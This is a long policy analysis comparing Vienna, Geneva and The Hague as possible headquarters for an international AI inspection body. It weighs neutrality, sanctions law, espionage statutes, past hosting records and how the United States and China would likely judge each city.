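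The Netherlands gave up neutrality after the German invasion of 1940 and was a founding member of NATO in 1949. The Hague hosted the NATO summit in June 2025 and houses part of the agency that runs the alliance's communications systems. If an ally were attacked, the Netherlands would have to help. A war over Taiwan would not automatically trigger that duty, because NATO's defence clause covers attacks in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic area. But the Dutch government could still choose to support the United States, whereas neutrality would keep Austria and Switzerland from taking part.

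A monitoring body would benefit from its host's neutrality mainly in such a crisis, when it would need to keep its staff, files and connections to both sides. In quieter times, Austria and Switzerland differ less from the Netherlands than their neutral status suggests. Both joined NATO's partnership programme in the 1990s, signed up to a joint European project for buying air defences, and cooperate with Western intelligence services.

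### Sanctions and EU law

Sanctions law separates Geneva from Vienna and The Hague, because EU sanctions directly bind companies and banks in Austria and the Netherlands. EU member states adopt sanctions unanimously, so either government could veto a measure that would harm an organisation it hosts, but it could not ignore the measure once it was adopted.

Switzerland has no vote on EU sanctions and no duty to adopt them, but a 2002 statute lets its Federal Council adopt the sanctions of the country's main trading partners. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia. It has since adopted most of the later ones, but declined, for example, to ban the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. Russia still refused in August 2022 to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland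 was no longer neutral.

Delegates to an AI body would be fairly safe from EU travel bans, which contain an exception for member states that must admit people because they host an international organisation. In February 2023, 81 delegates from 20 countries asked Austria to keep out Russians who were under EU sanctions and were due to attend a meeting in Vienna. The meeting was of the parliamentary assembly of the OSCE, a security organisation with its headquarters in the city. Austria said its duties as host left it no choice and issued the visas. Two months earlier, Poland had refused to admit Russia's foreign minister to an OSCE meeting in Łódź, but Poland was only chairing the organisation that year and did not host its headquarters.

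Payments are less well protected. Suppose the EU froze the assets of a Chinese company whose data centre the body was monitoring, and the body owed the company money for damaged equipment. A bank in Vienna or The Hague would need official permission to make the payment. A bank in Geneva would need it only if Switzerland had adopted the same freeze, although a large Swiss bank might refuse the transfer anyway to avoid trouble abroad.

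Switzerland is outside the EU, which would be a disadvantage for Geneva if the United States sanctioned the body itself, as it has done with the International Criminal Court (ICC). The EU's blocking statute covers companies in Austria and the Netherlands but not Swiss ones, and Switzerland has no close equivalent. This is a fairly small advantage for Vienna and The Hague, because there are doubts about how well the statute works.

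### Inspectors, laboratories and computers

Vienna has the broadest experience of verification. The IAEA has run cameras, seals and remote sensors in nuclear plants for decades, and its laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside the city, analyse the samples its inspectors collect. The test-ban commission has experience sending readings from hostile or remote places to one data centre and convincing governments that nobody has altered them. An AI body could recruit from both, at least for work on monitoring equipment, but neither has much reason to employ people who can examine training code.

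The Hague hosts the OPCW, which opened a Centre for Chemistry and Technology outside the city in 2023. The centre cost about €34 million and has laboratories and space for training inspectors. The city also has many people who handle digital evidence, at Europol's cybercrime centre, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and the international courts. Their work is closer than chemistry to checking an AI training log, because they have to show that a file is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it.

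Geneva has no arms inspectorate. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support office there but no inspectors. The city does host standard-setters, above all the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. It also has CERN, a very large physics laboratory with long experience of spreading data across computers in many countries. Switzerland also has a supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia processors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Swiss would have to register this machine, and inspectors could practise on it before visiting less friendly places.

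Since experts can move, these differences would mostly affect the first two or three years, when a new body borrows people and equipment from nearby organisations.

### Laws against spying

Vienna's reputation as a city of spies has a legal basis. The Austrian criminal code punishes anyone who runs or supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of Austria", and a separate offence covers military intelligence for a foreign power. Someone who stole an international organisation's political or technical secrets without harming Austria could therefore argue that neither offence applied.

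Foreign intelligence services, including friendly ones, have long taken advantage of Vienna's position. In June 2018 the Austrian newspaper Der Standard and the magazine Profil reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had monitored about 2,000 telephone, fax and email connections in Austria between 1999 and 2006, including the IAEA's.

Austria is now trying to close the gap. The justice ministry drafted a bill in April 2026, but it stalled in coalition talks, according to News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026). On 11 November the government announced an agreement. The bill would make it a crime to spy against the interests of international organisations and raise the penalties for espionage, according to News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026). SPÖ (2026), one of the governing parties, says spying on EU and UN bodies based in Austria will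 be a separate offence. The bill also covers sabotage for foreign powers and the recruitment of "disposable agents", whom foreign services hire over social media for small jobs.

The need for the reform is unusually uncontroversial. NEOS (2026), another coalition party, says that Austria was attractive to foreign intelligence services, especially Russia's, for far too long. The opposition Grüne (2026) call the gap serious and the reform overdue. The bill was entering public consultation in November and parliament had not yet voted on it, so the founders of an AI body should wait for the final wording to see whether it protects a new organisation from the first day, and whether an office not established by treaty counts as an international organisation.

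Even with a better law, Austria needs investigators whom foreign services trust. In February 2018 police raided the offices of its domestic intelligence agency in a case that later largely collapsed, and several partner services became reluctant to share information with the agency. Austria replaced the agency in 2021. In March 2024 it arrested Egisto Ott, a former officer of the old agency, on suspicion of passing information to Russia, which he denied. A monitoring body in Vienna would depend on the new agency to warn it about infiltrators, and that agency has had only a few years to regain foreign services' trust.

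Swiss law was already broader. Its offence of political espionage covers spying for a foreign state to the detriment of Switzerland or of people and organisations there, and a prosecutor could plausibly apply it to spying on an international body in Geneva. The offence of economic espionage fits less well because the stolen secret needs a connection with Switzerland, and a report on a data centre in Texas might have none. The Federal Council must also authorise prosecutions for political crimes, so ministers could let a case drop to avoid annoying a powerful government.

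The Netherlands has the newest statute, which since May 2025 has made it a crime to help a foreign government in ways that endanger important Dutch interests, such as critical infrastructure or advanced technology, even when no state secret is involved. The maximum sentence is eight years, or twelve in the most serious cases. Prosecutors might still have to explain how a theft from an AI body harmed the Netherlands. They could point to the country's security and its standing as a host, but a clause that named international organisations, like the one planned in Austria, would be clearer.

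The three governments also differ in how they deal with spies whom diplomatic immunity protects from prosecution. In the spring of 2022 the Netherlands expelled 17 Russian intelligence officers and Austria expelled four diplomats, while Switzerland expelled none. The Swiss intelligence service estimated the following year that at least a third of the roughly 220 staff at Russia's missions in Switzerland probably worked for Russian intelligence. Many of them would be close to a monitoring body in Geneva. But expelling diplomats also causes problems for a host, because the organisation needs every member to keep a working mission in the city.

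### Crypto AG

Switzerland's awkward history with spying is different. For decades, governments encrypted their messages with machines from Crypto AG, a company near Zug that benefited from Switzerland's reputation for good engineering and neutrality. It sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military regimes.

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG, through a foundation in Liechtenstein, for about $5.75 million. They had its machines designed with hidden weaknesses that let them read customers' messages. Iran became suspicious and in 1992 arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who seems to have known nothing about the operation and spent nine months in prison. The BND sold its share soon afterwards, but the CIA stayed on until 2018. The Washington Post and two broadcasters, ZDF in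 Germany and SRF in Switzerland, revealed the operation in February 2020, relying largely on the CIA's internal history.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption devices. The Swiss service later used the weaknesses in those devices to collect information itself, but the Federal Council learned of the matter only at the end of 2019. For a quarter of a century, ministers could therefore have sincerely but wrongly assured any organisation in Geneva that nobody in their government was involved.

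The Crypto AG affair doesn't make Geneva much worse than its two rivals. A 2020 history by the Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs describes how a group of European signals intelligence services, including the Dutch one, shared information about weak cipher machines and read messages sent on them. The Soviet Union and China never trusted Crypto AG and did not buy from it.

An AI monitoring body would face the same problem when it bought encryption, power meters or cameras. Manufacture in a neutral country would be little evidence that a device was secure, so the founders would do better to let American and Chinese engineers take apart devices chosen at random from each delivery. They could also require the host to disclose any interest its intelligence services have in the body's suppliers, although a host with a secret interest would presumably not disclose it.

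### How the three have treated their guests

The Netherlands has the most impressive record under pressure. It caught the Russian team outside the OPCW and has stood by the ICC through the American sanctions, though critics want it to do more. Its constitution requires the government to promote the international legal order and gives binding treaties precedence over conflicting statutes. A Dutch court could therefore apply a headquarters agreement even if parliament later passed a contrary law.

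Swiss courts usually apply a treaty over a conflicting statute, but under a doctrine from the 1973 case *Schubert*, they may follow the statute if parliament knowingly departed from the treaty. In Austria a treaty normally has the same rank as an ordinary statute, so Austrian courts could apply a later statute instead. Conflicts between treaties and statutes are rare in all three countries, although the OPEC case shows that the Austrian constitution can also limit a treaty's effect.

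Austria otherwise has a good reputation with the organisations it hosts. Besides granting the Russian visas in 2023, it has hosted negotiations between adversaries, most notably the talks that produced the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Switzerland has even more experience with this. Geneva hosted the General Assembly's debate on Palestine in 1988, and the American and Russian presidents chose the city for their 2021 summit.

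Geneva's main advantage may be its large diplomatic community. It has about 40 international organisations and permanent missions from nearly every state, so a small country could follow an AI body's work without opening a new mission. That would matter a great deal to a body with a conference of all member states, but very little to one run by the United States and China.

### Money, buildings and power

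Austria has long been generous to the international organisations it hosts. Those in the Vienna International Centre pay a token rent of one schilling a year, or about seven euro cents. Austria also pays half the cost of major repairs there, through a fund it shares with the UN, the IAEA, UNIDO and the test-ban commission. A committee of the five parties must agree unanimously on which repairs count as major, as Bundeskanzleramt's *Internationales Zentrum Wien; Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zur Verwaltung des Gemeinsamen Fonds* (2026) explains. Austria can therefore refuse to share the cost of a particular repair, which matters for an organisation whose server rooms would need frequent rebuilding.

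The Dutch and the Swiss mostly help with premises through rent-free periods and loans. The Netherlands gave the ICC ten years without rent in its first building, then lent it up to €200 million at 2.5 per cent interest for a permanent one. In Geneva, a foundation set up by the federal and cantonal governments in 1964 makes interest-free construction loans, which organisations can repay over up to 50 years. An organisation that borrows this way gets its own building but owes money to its host.

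Electricity might be harder to get than offices. In much of the Netherlands the grid is so full that companies wait years for a large new connection, and the national government has restricted the largest data centres to a few places. In Austria, Pröll's plan for data centres is "small, green, decentralised", with several sites working together as one. That could suit backup copies of a chip register, but a test cluster for the newest models would need one large, heavily guarded site. The Greens complain that Austria has no national plan for where to put such sites or how to power them. Any of the three governments could make an exception for a body it badly wanted to host, so the founders should ask each how many megawatts it would provide before they choose.

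### Geneva's funding crisis and its AI calendar

Geneva is trying to keep the international organisations it already hosts. Several governments, above all the United States, have paid their UN contributions late or reduced them, and the UN has responded by cutting thousands of jobs and moving others to cheaper cities. *Rival cities vie to 'poach' international organisations from Geneva* (Ruehl, 2026) describes how EU capitals and Gulf states are competing for influence by trying to lure away organisations and their staff. The Swiss government proposed spending 269 million francs over several years to keep the city attractive.

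Host states are competing for organisations, so the founders of an AI body are in a strong position to negotiate. Geneva has experienced staff looking for work, and its host government has good reason to be generous. A credible offer from Geneva would probably lead Vienna to improve its own. But states that have stopped paying for health and human rights might one day stop paying for inspectors too, and a free building doesn't cover salaries. An organisation that has moved once for money can also be tempted to move again, which would be expensive for a body with secure laboratories and would endanger its archives.

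Geneva is ahead of Vienna and The Hague in AI diplomacy. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there in July 2026. The dialogue covered the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose main warning was that existing safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology, according to APA-OTS. The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, argued there that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The ITU's AI for Good summit, an annual event launched in 2017, drew a record number of visitors to Geneva the same week, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026).

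Switzerland will also host the next international AI summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and have since been held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The 2027 summit would be a good time for Switzerland to offer a seat, and Austria's strategy is due at about the same time. But hosting conferences does little by itself to improve a city's chances, as Geneva's failed bid for the OPCW showed.

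### Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Nairobi

A seat outside Europe would appeal to governments that think Europe already has enough organisations. Singapore is the most obvious candidate on technical grounds, because it has reliable power, many data centres and officials who understand AI. It has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and in 2018 it hosted the first meeting between an American president and a North Korean leader. It has never hosted a large inspectorate, and its government has lately put more effort into incident reporting than into attracting a headquarters. American forces also use its naval and air bases, so it isn't neutral as Austria is.

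Abu Dhabi would offer far more money and electricity than any European city could, and it has hosted IRENA since 2009. But the United Arab Emirates has not accepted the IAEA's immunities agreement, American troops are stationed near the city, and Iranian missiles can reach it. The country also wants to be a major AI power, so the host would be one of the states with the most to hide from inspectors.

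Nairobi is the cheapest of the UN's headquarters cities and the only one in a developing country, which could win it many votes in a large conference. Kenya has also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Its weak points are computing power and, more seriously, personal safety. A whistleblower would hesitate to travel there, because in November 2024 unidentified men seized the Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi, and he reappeared days later before a military court in Uganda.

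### Matching the city to the work

The choice among the three European cities depends on what the body would keep at its headquarters. If it stored copies of advanced models, catching spies would matter most, which favours The Hague because the Dutch have done that best. If it left most sensitive material at the inspected sites and mainly needed inspectors, sensors and access for every delegation, Vienna would be the better choice, provided Austria's parliament passes the espionage bill. Geneva would suit an office for standards and incident reports, which needs many governments present and holds few secrets.

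| Test | Vienna | Geneva | The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality and alliances | Neutral by constitutional law; in the EU | Neutral; government decides much of the policy | NATO member |
| Sanctions | Bound by EU sanctions, with a vote on them | Free to choose; adopted most of those on Russia | Bound by EU sanctions, with a vote on them |
| Inspectorates and laboratories | IAEA, test-ban commission | None; has the ITU and CERN | OPCW, digital forensics |
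| Law on spying against organisations | Gap; bill in consultation in November 2026 | Probably covers it; government must authorise prosecution | Broad since 2025; harm to Dutch interests needed |
| Record as host | Admitted sanctioned delegates; court struck down OPEC's immunity | Long practice with adversaries; Crypto AG | Stopped spies at the OPCW; has stood by the ICC |
| Money and buildings | Token rent, half of major repairs | Interest-free building loans | Rent-free years, cheap loans; crowded power grid |

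## How would the United States and China judge the choice of seat?

Even a good host would be of little use if the United States or China refused to send its secrets there. Neither government has agreed that there should be an AI inspectorate, or said where it would want one to sit. Any prediction of their choice is therefore an inference, mainly from how they have treated similar organisations and where they have been willing to meet.

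### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed it a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to Stan (2026), *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

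The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). That makes 28, and the 29th may be China. The United States and almost all of its European allies stayed out.

China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body, guided by the purposes of the UN Charter, that will promote cooperation and global governance and keep the development of AI beneficial, safe and fair. These broad aims do not require inspectors. The headquarters will be in Shanghai. News reports of the signing do not describe the staff's immunities, which China may grant in a separate headquarters agreement, as hosts usually do.

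China seems to have wanted one AI organisation of its own, based in Shanghai and aimed at developing countries, and seems not to have decided where others should go. Its foreign ministry presented the plan as a response to the wishes of the Global South and a way to narrow the gap in access to AI. An inspectorate elsewhere would not compete with those aims. China might even accept a European seat for the inspectors in return for a senior post, much as the United States accepted Vienna in 1957 and got its candidate for director general.

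China would probably also care who chose the city. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary published before the November talks by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that China should take full part in discussions of AI and that more countries should have a voice. If the United States and its allies picked a seat before inviting China, China would find it harder to accept, even if it liked the city.

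### China's quarrels in The Hague

China's best-known grievance against The Hague is an arbitration ruling on the South China Sea. The Philippines began the case over Chinese claims there in 2013, under the UN's law of the sea convention. Five arbitrators heard it in The Hague, with the Permanent Court of Arbitration as their secretariat. China refused to take part. On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators found that China's claim to historic rights over the resources of most of that sea had no legal basis. China called the award null and void and has never accepted it.

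China's main argument was that it had not consented to arbitration. In 2006 it had formally excluded disputes over sea boundaries from compulsory arbitration, and it said this was one. Chinese officials also attacked the choice of arbitrators, because a Japanese judge had appointed four of the five. The judge had to do so partly because China would not name anyone. Neither complaint was about the Dutch government, which had no part in the decision. In December 2024 Chinese lawyers argued in the same building, the Peace Palace, when the International Court of Justice heard a case on climate change.

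The award is therefore better evidence of what China would want in the treaty than of where it would accept an office. China would very likely resist any clause that let outside judges rule on its conduct without its agreement, as it did when it accepted the IAEA's immunities. The name of the city might still be a political problem in China.

The disputes over chips are more serious for The Hague because the Dutch government is a party to them. ASML, based in Veldhoven, makes the world's most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and no other company can make its best model. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept that model out of China since 2019. It also began requiring export licences for some older machines in September 2023, and for more of them a year later. Each time, China's government protested that Washington was forcing other countries to hold back Chinese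 industry.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law from 1952 to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The minister cited fears that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive days later. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers on three continents began to run short of chips. The minister suspended the order in November, but the fight for control of Nexperia continued.

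Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia's chief executive would probably have to go if the company was to escape US export restrictions. The minister denied acting under American pressure. Even if the denial is true, a Chinese negotiator would still have reason to ask whether the Netherlands could be a neutral host, because the body would count chips and the Netherlands helps decide which chips China can make.

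### What Washington opposes

Donald Trump's statements on AI rules have varied with the occasion. On the day of his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Yet he told NBC the same day that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails". They had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

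The American position on the UN has been steadier. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had announced in January that it would leave 66 international organisations, including IRENA, but it stayed in the IAEA and the OPCW.

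The United States evidently sees some use in inspecting other countries. It kept the two inspectorates, and Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that it would develop an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Vienna were accusing Iran of obstructing the IAEA. But Washington dislikes regulation of American companies, particularly by a body in which it can be outvoted, and it might resist an AI inspectorate on those grounds wherever the office was.

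The AI race would also affect how the United States judges a seat. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. The administration would therefore look closely at any plan to install such chips in a laboratory where Chinese officials work.

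### From Vienna to Shenzhen

American negotiators know Vienna and Geneva well. Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in 1961, and Carter and Brezhnev signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons there in 1979. Several later nuclear treaties came out of long talks in Geneva. China has less history of arms control in either city. It declined to join the United States and Russia for talks on nuclear weapons in Vienna in June 2020. The American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, posted a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags, which China's foreign ministry called unserious.

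Beijing and Washington have used both Geneva and Vienna for talks with each other, usually when relations were bad. Their ambassadors began meeting in Geneva in 1955, when the United States did not recognise the Communist government. In May 2023, three months after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Wang Yi and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, talked for more than eight hours in Vienna. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. A year later, their trade negotiators met there and agreed to suspend most of the tariffs imposed in their trade war.

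In 2026, with relations warmer, the United States and China discussed AI without meeting in a third country. Officials held a first AI dialogue in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

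The incident channel would resemble a monitoring body on a smaller scale, but each government would report its own problems and nobody would check. Its basic design was still unclear two months later. Public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In its commentary on the talks, 玉渊谭天 suggested that the two sides settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a side that failed to report. Settling the last point would be a first step towards enforcement, since the channel would otherwise depend on goodwill.

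US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named Shenzhen as the site of the November talks, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but there seems to be no public account of a separate session between officials. Five days later, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步該谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due in November and reported no result.

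Each side has given its own account of the outcome. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The official Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, according to 杨 and 王 (2026) in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military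 AI*.

The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they ever agreed on an inspectorate, they might at first want to alternate its meetings between the two countries in the same way. That would work only as long as official visits continued. An inspectorate has to keep working after a balloon incident or a collapse in trade talks, and at such times the two governments have met in Austria or Switzerland.

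### Vienna

China could object that Austria is not neutral on sanctions. As an EU member, Austria must apply EU sanctions, and the EU has already listed Chinese companies that it accuses of supplying Russia's army. If the EU added a Chinese AI company to that list, Austria would be enforcing sanctions against a company that the monitoring body it hosts was inspecting.

Austria could protect the body fairly well from new EU sanctions, because they need its consent and it could insist on an exception for the body's payments and visitors before agreeing. It also admitted sanctioned Russian delegates in 2023. China has had experience of Vienna as a host since it joined the IAEA in 1984, and it has kept its mission there throughout.

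The United States would probably worry about theft in Vienna, at least until Austria's parliament passes the new espionage bill. Washington has tolerated spying there since 1957, but the IAEA's files mainly concern nuclear material, much of it outside the United States, while an AI body could hold the training code of American companies. Passing the bill and keeping the code at the data centres would both help, but neither would satisfy an official who thought the code should never leave American control.

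Austria has made its case harder in Washington by describing its proposed AI centre as part of the UN. The founders of an inspectorate could avoid this problem by making it independent, with its own members and budget, like the IAEA, which reports to the UN but does not take orders from it.

### Geneva

The same problem is worse in Geneva. The UN held its first global dialogue on AI there, and the International Telecommunication Union, whose secretary-general until 2022 was Chinese, sets technical standards there. To an American official who rejects UN control of AI, a new office in the city might look like a first step toward that control. But the World Trade Organization and CERN are also in Geneva, and neither belongs to the UN. Bessent was willing to negotiate about tariffs there in 2025. The objection is really to a legal link with the UN, which the founders can leave out of the treaty.

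China's main concern would be what Switzerland would do in a war over Taiwan. Switzerland chose to adopt the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, so a Chinese planner would have to assume that it might also join sanctions on China.

Switzerland's record on China itself is more reassuring. In 2021 the EU sanctioned four Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The sanctions bound Austria and the Netherlands, but Switzerland did not adopt them. Switzerland has also had a free-trade agreement with China since 2014. This record does not guarantee that Switzerland would stay out of sanctions in a war over Taiwan, which would put much more pressure on it than Xinjiang did.

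### The Hague

The Dutch would answer China by pointing to the OPCW in The Hague. China has received hundreds of its inspections and sits on its council, and the quarrels over ASML and Nexperia have not stopped either. A headquarters agreement would also prevent the Dutch government from restricting the body's equipment as it restricts ASML's exports. These points answer the legal concern well, but they do less to remove the suspicion that a Dutch government under American pressure would quietly help Washington, and China could read the Nexperia papers as evidence that it would.

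The United States would have a different complaint, because The Hague is the seat of the International Criminal Court, which it is trying to make back down through sanctions. American hostility to the court long predates this presidency. A 2002 law, which critics nicknamed the Hague Invasion Act, authorises "all means necessary" to free Americans whom the court detains. American officials might not want to send company secrets to a city whose government has promised to defend the court.

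For the Americans, the ICC's presence in The Hague is more of an embarrassment than a reason to refuse the city. The United States remains a member of the OPCW, a few kilometres from the court, and the Netherlands is an ally that shares intelligence with it and has followed its lead on chip exports. But the facts that make The Hague acceptable to Washington also worry Beijing. If both governments had a veto over the seat, The Hague would probably be the first of the three European cities to be ruled out.

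### Shanghai

No plausible American administration would send its companies' secrets to a body in Shanghai. China would be both the host and one of the two most important inspected states, so its security services could watch every inspector planning a visit to a Chinese data centre. The body might also be unable to equip its laboratory. According to AsiaOne, the best chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, and testing the newest models might take better ones.

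A defender of Shanghai could point to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016. Britain, France and Germany joined, although Washington had urged its allies to stay away. China gave the bank immunities, and it has operated without a break. But in June 2023 its head of communications, a Canadian named Bob Pickard, resigned and left the country at once, saying that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied this and an internal review found no evidence for it, but Canada froze its activity in the bank. The bank survived the accusation, but a similar one might destroy an inspectorate, whether or not it was true.

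China might also have reservations about hosting. It would have to admit hundreds of foreign inspectors, some of them American, with sealed bags and encrypted lines that Chinese police could not lawfully search or intercept. China's spying and secrecy laws are based on the opposite principle, that the authorities may inspect such material. If the United States did not join a body based in Shanghai, the body could inspect Chinese data centres but not American ones, which would put China at a disadvantage. For these reasons, Chinese officials might prefer Vienna.

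### An American city

If the seat were San Francisco, close to several of the leading AI companies, recruiting would be easy and inspectors could drive to some of the most important sites. China would object that the United States has refused visas to people the UN had invited, has intercepted the UN's communications, and can withdraw an organisation's immunity by executive order. It would also cite July 2020, when the United States gave it 72 hours to close its consulate in Houston, which American officials called a centre of spying. A consulate isn't an international organisation, but a Chinese engineer at the body would need a visa from the same government.

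The United States would cite New York, where China has worked at the UN since it took over the Chinese seat in 1971. China stayed through some very bad years in relations between the two countries and has not asked to move the headquarters. But the comparison is imperfect, because delegates in New York mostly make speeches and negotiate texts, and China keeps no secrets in the building. China could lose much more if American agencies read the register of all the chips it has.

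The United States might not want to be the host. The FBI has long treated foreign missions in New York as cover for spies, and an inspectorate in San Francisco would give Chinese officials a permanent reason to be near the laboratories that the US government most wants to protect. American companies could also sue the body more easily if it were based there. Hosting would give the United States influence over the body, but other countries would know this, and the body's findings against them would carry less weight.

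If both powers have to agree, their two home cities can therefore be ruled out with some confidence. The choice between Vienna and Geneva is much closer. Americans and Chinese have long used both cities, and the founders or the host could write into law a remedy for every serious objection to either. That is a weak recommendation, but Vienna was chosen in 1956 for little more than being acceptable to everyone.

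### Does the address matter much?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it hardly matters whether the office is in Vienna or Geneva. On this view, a government trusts an inspectorate if it can block decisions it finds unacceptable, knows who the inspectors are and can see what the other side is doing.

The nuclear test-ban talks strongly support the sceptic's view that the seat matters less than other terms. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took only months to agree on Vienna for their inspectorate, but they never founded it because they could not agree on voting, staff and inspections. In March 1961 the Soviet Union rejected a single neutral administrator and demanded a council of three, with one Western, one Communist and one neutral member, each holding a veto. The two sides also disagreed about how many of the staff at monitoring posts should be foreigners.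 The Western powers wanted as many as 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviets offered three. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no inspectors and no headquarters.

Other cases hold the address fixed and vary the rest. The OPCW and the ICC share a city and a host, but the United States pays for the first and has sanctioned the second, because the court claims power over people whose government never joined. UNSCOM and its successor both had their headquarters in New York. UNSCOM became notorious for its links to American intelligence and UNMOVIC largely did not, and the main changes were in who paid the staff and who received the information. (Iraq also admitted UNMOVIC under threat of invasion, so its cooperation proves less than it seems to.)

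The OPCW faced a crisis in June 2018, when its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the secretariat name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and China opposed this, and Russia has accused the organisation of political bias ever since. The crisis arose because a majority had given the inspectors a new power over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council, not because anything had changed in The Hague. An AI inspectorate that could acquire new powers by majority vote would alarm China and the United States equally.

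Staffing can matter more than the seat, even for personal safety. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, flew home from its headquarters in Lyon and disappeared. China then announced that it was investigating him for bribery, and a court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison. France, the host state, could not protect him once he was in China. A Chinese inspector in Vienna would have the same reason to please Beijing as one in Shanghai, since the inspector's family and career would probably still be in China.

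This evidence is strong but biased, because every large inspectorate of the past 70 years has sat in a city that the great powers had already accepted. Nobody has tried putting one in Moscow or Beijing, so we cannot learn from history what happens when a great power does not accept the seat. These cases show only that the choice matters little among acceptable cities.

The seat and the voting rules expose a government to different risks. In a hypothetical case, the United States could choose between a body in Shanghai in which it had a veto and a body in Vienna in which a majority of 15 states could order inspections of American data centres. If the headquarters held only chip counts that both governments already had, Washington might well choose Shanghai, because the veto would protect it and a spy would learn little. If the headquarters held copies of American models, the veto would be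 worth much less, because it could block an inspection but could not reverse a theft.

China would face a similar choice between a body with a friendly majority seated in San Francisco and one with a hostile majority seated in Geneva. It would probably reject both, as is normal when an inspectorate depends on consent. Each power needs both rules it can accept and a location it can tolerate, and improving one does not make up for a complete lack of the other.

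The sceptic is right, then, that negotiators should spend most of their time on voting, staffing and access. They would do well to settle these first, with a short list of acceptable cities in reserve, because these decisions determine what the headquarters will hold and therefore how much harm its location could do. The exception is a body that stores models or training code, where Chinese or American negotiators would be right to ask about the location on the first day.

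## Can the body be built to depend less on one host?

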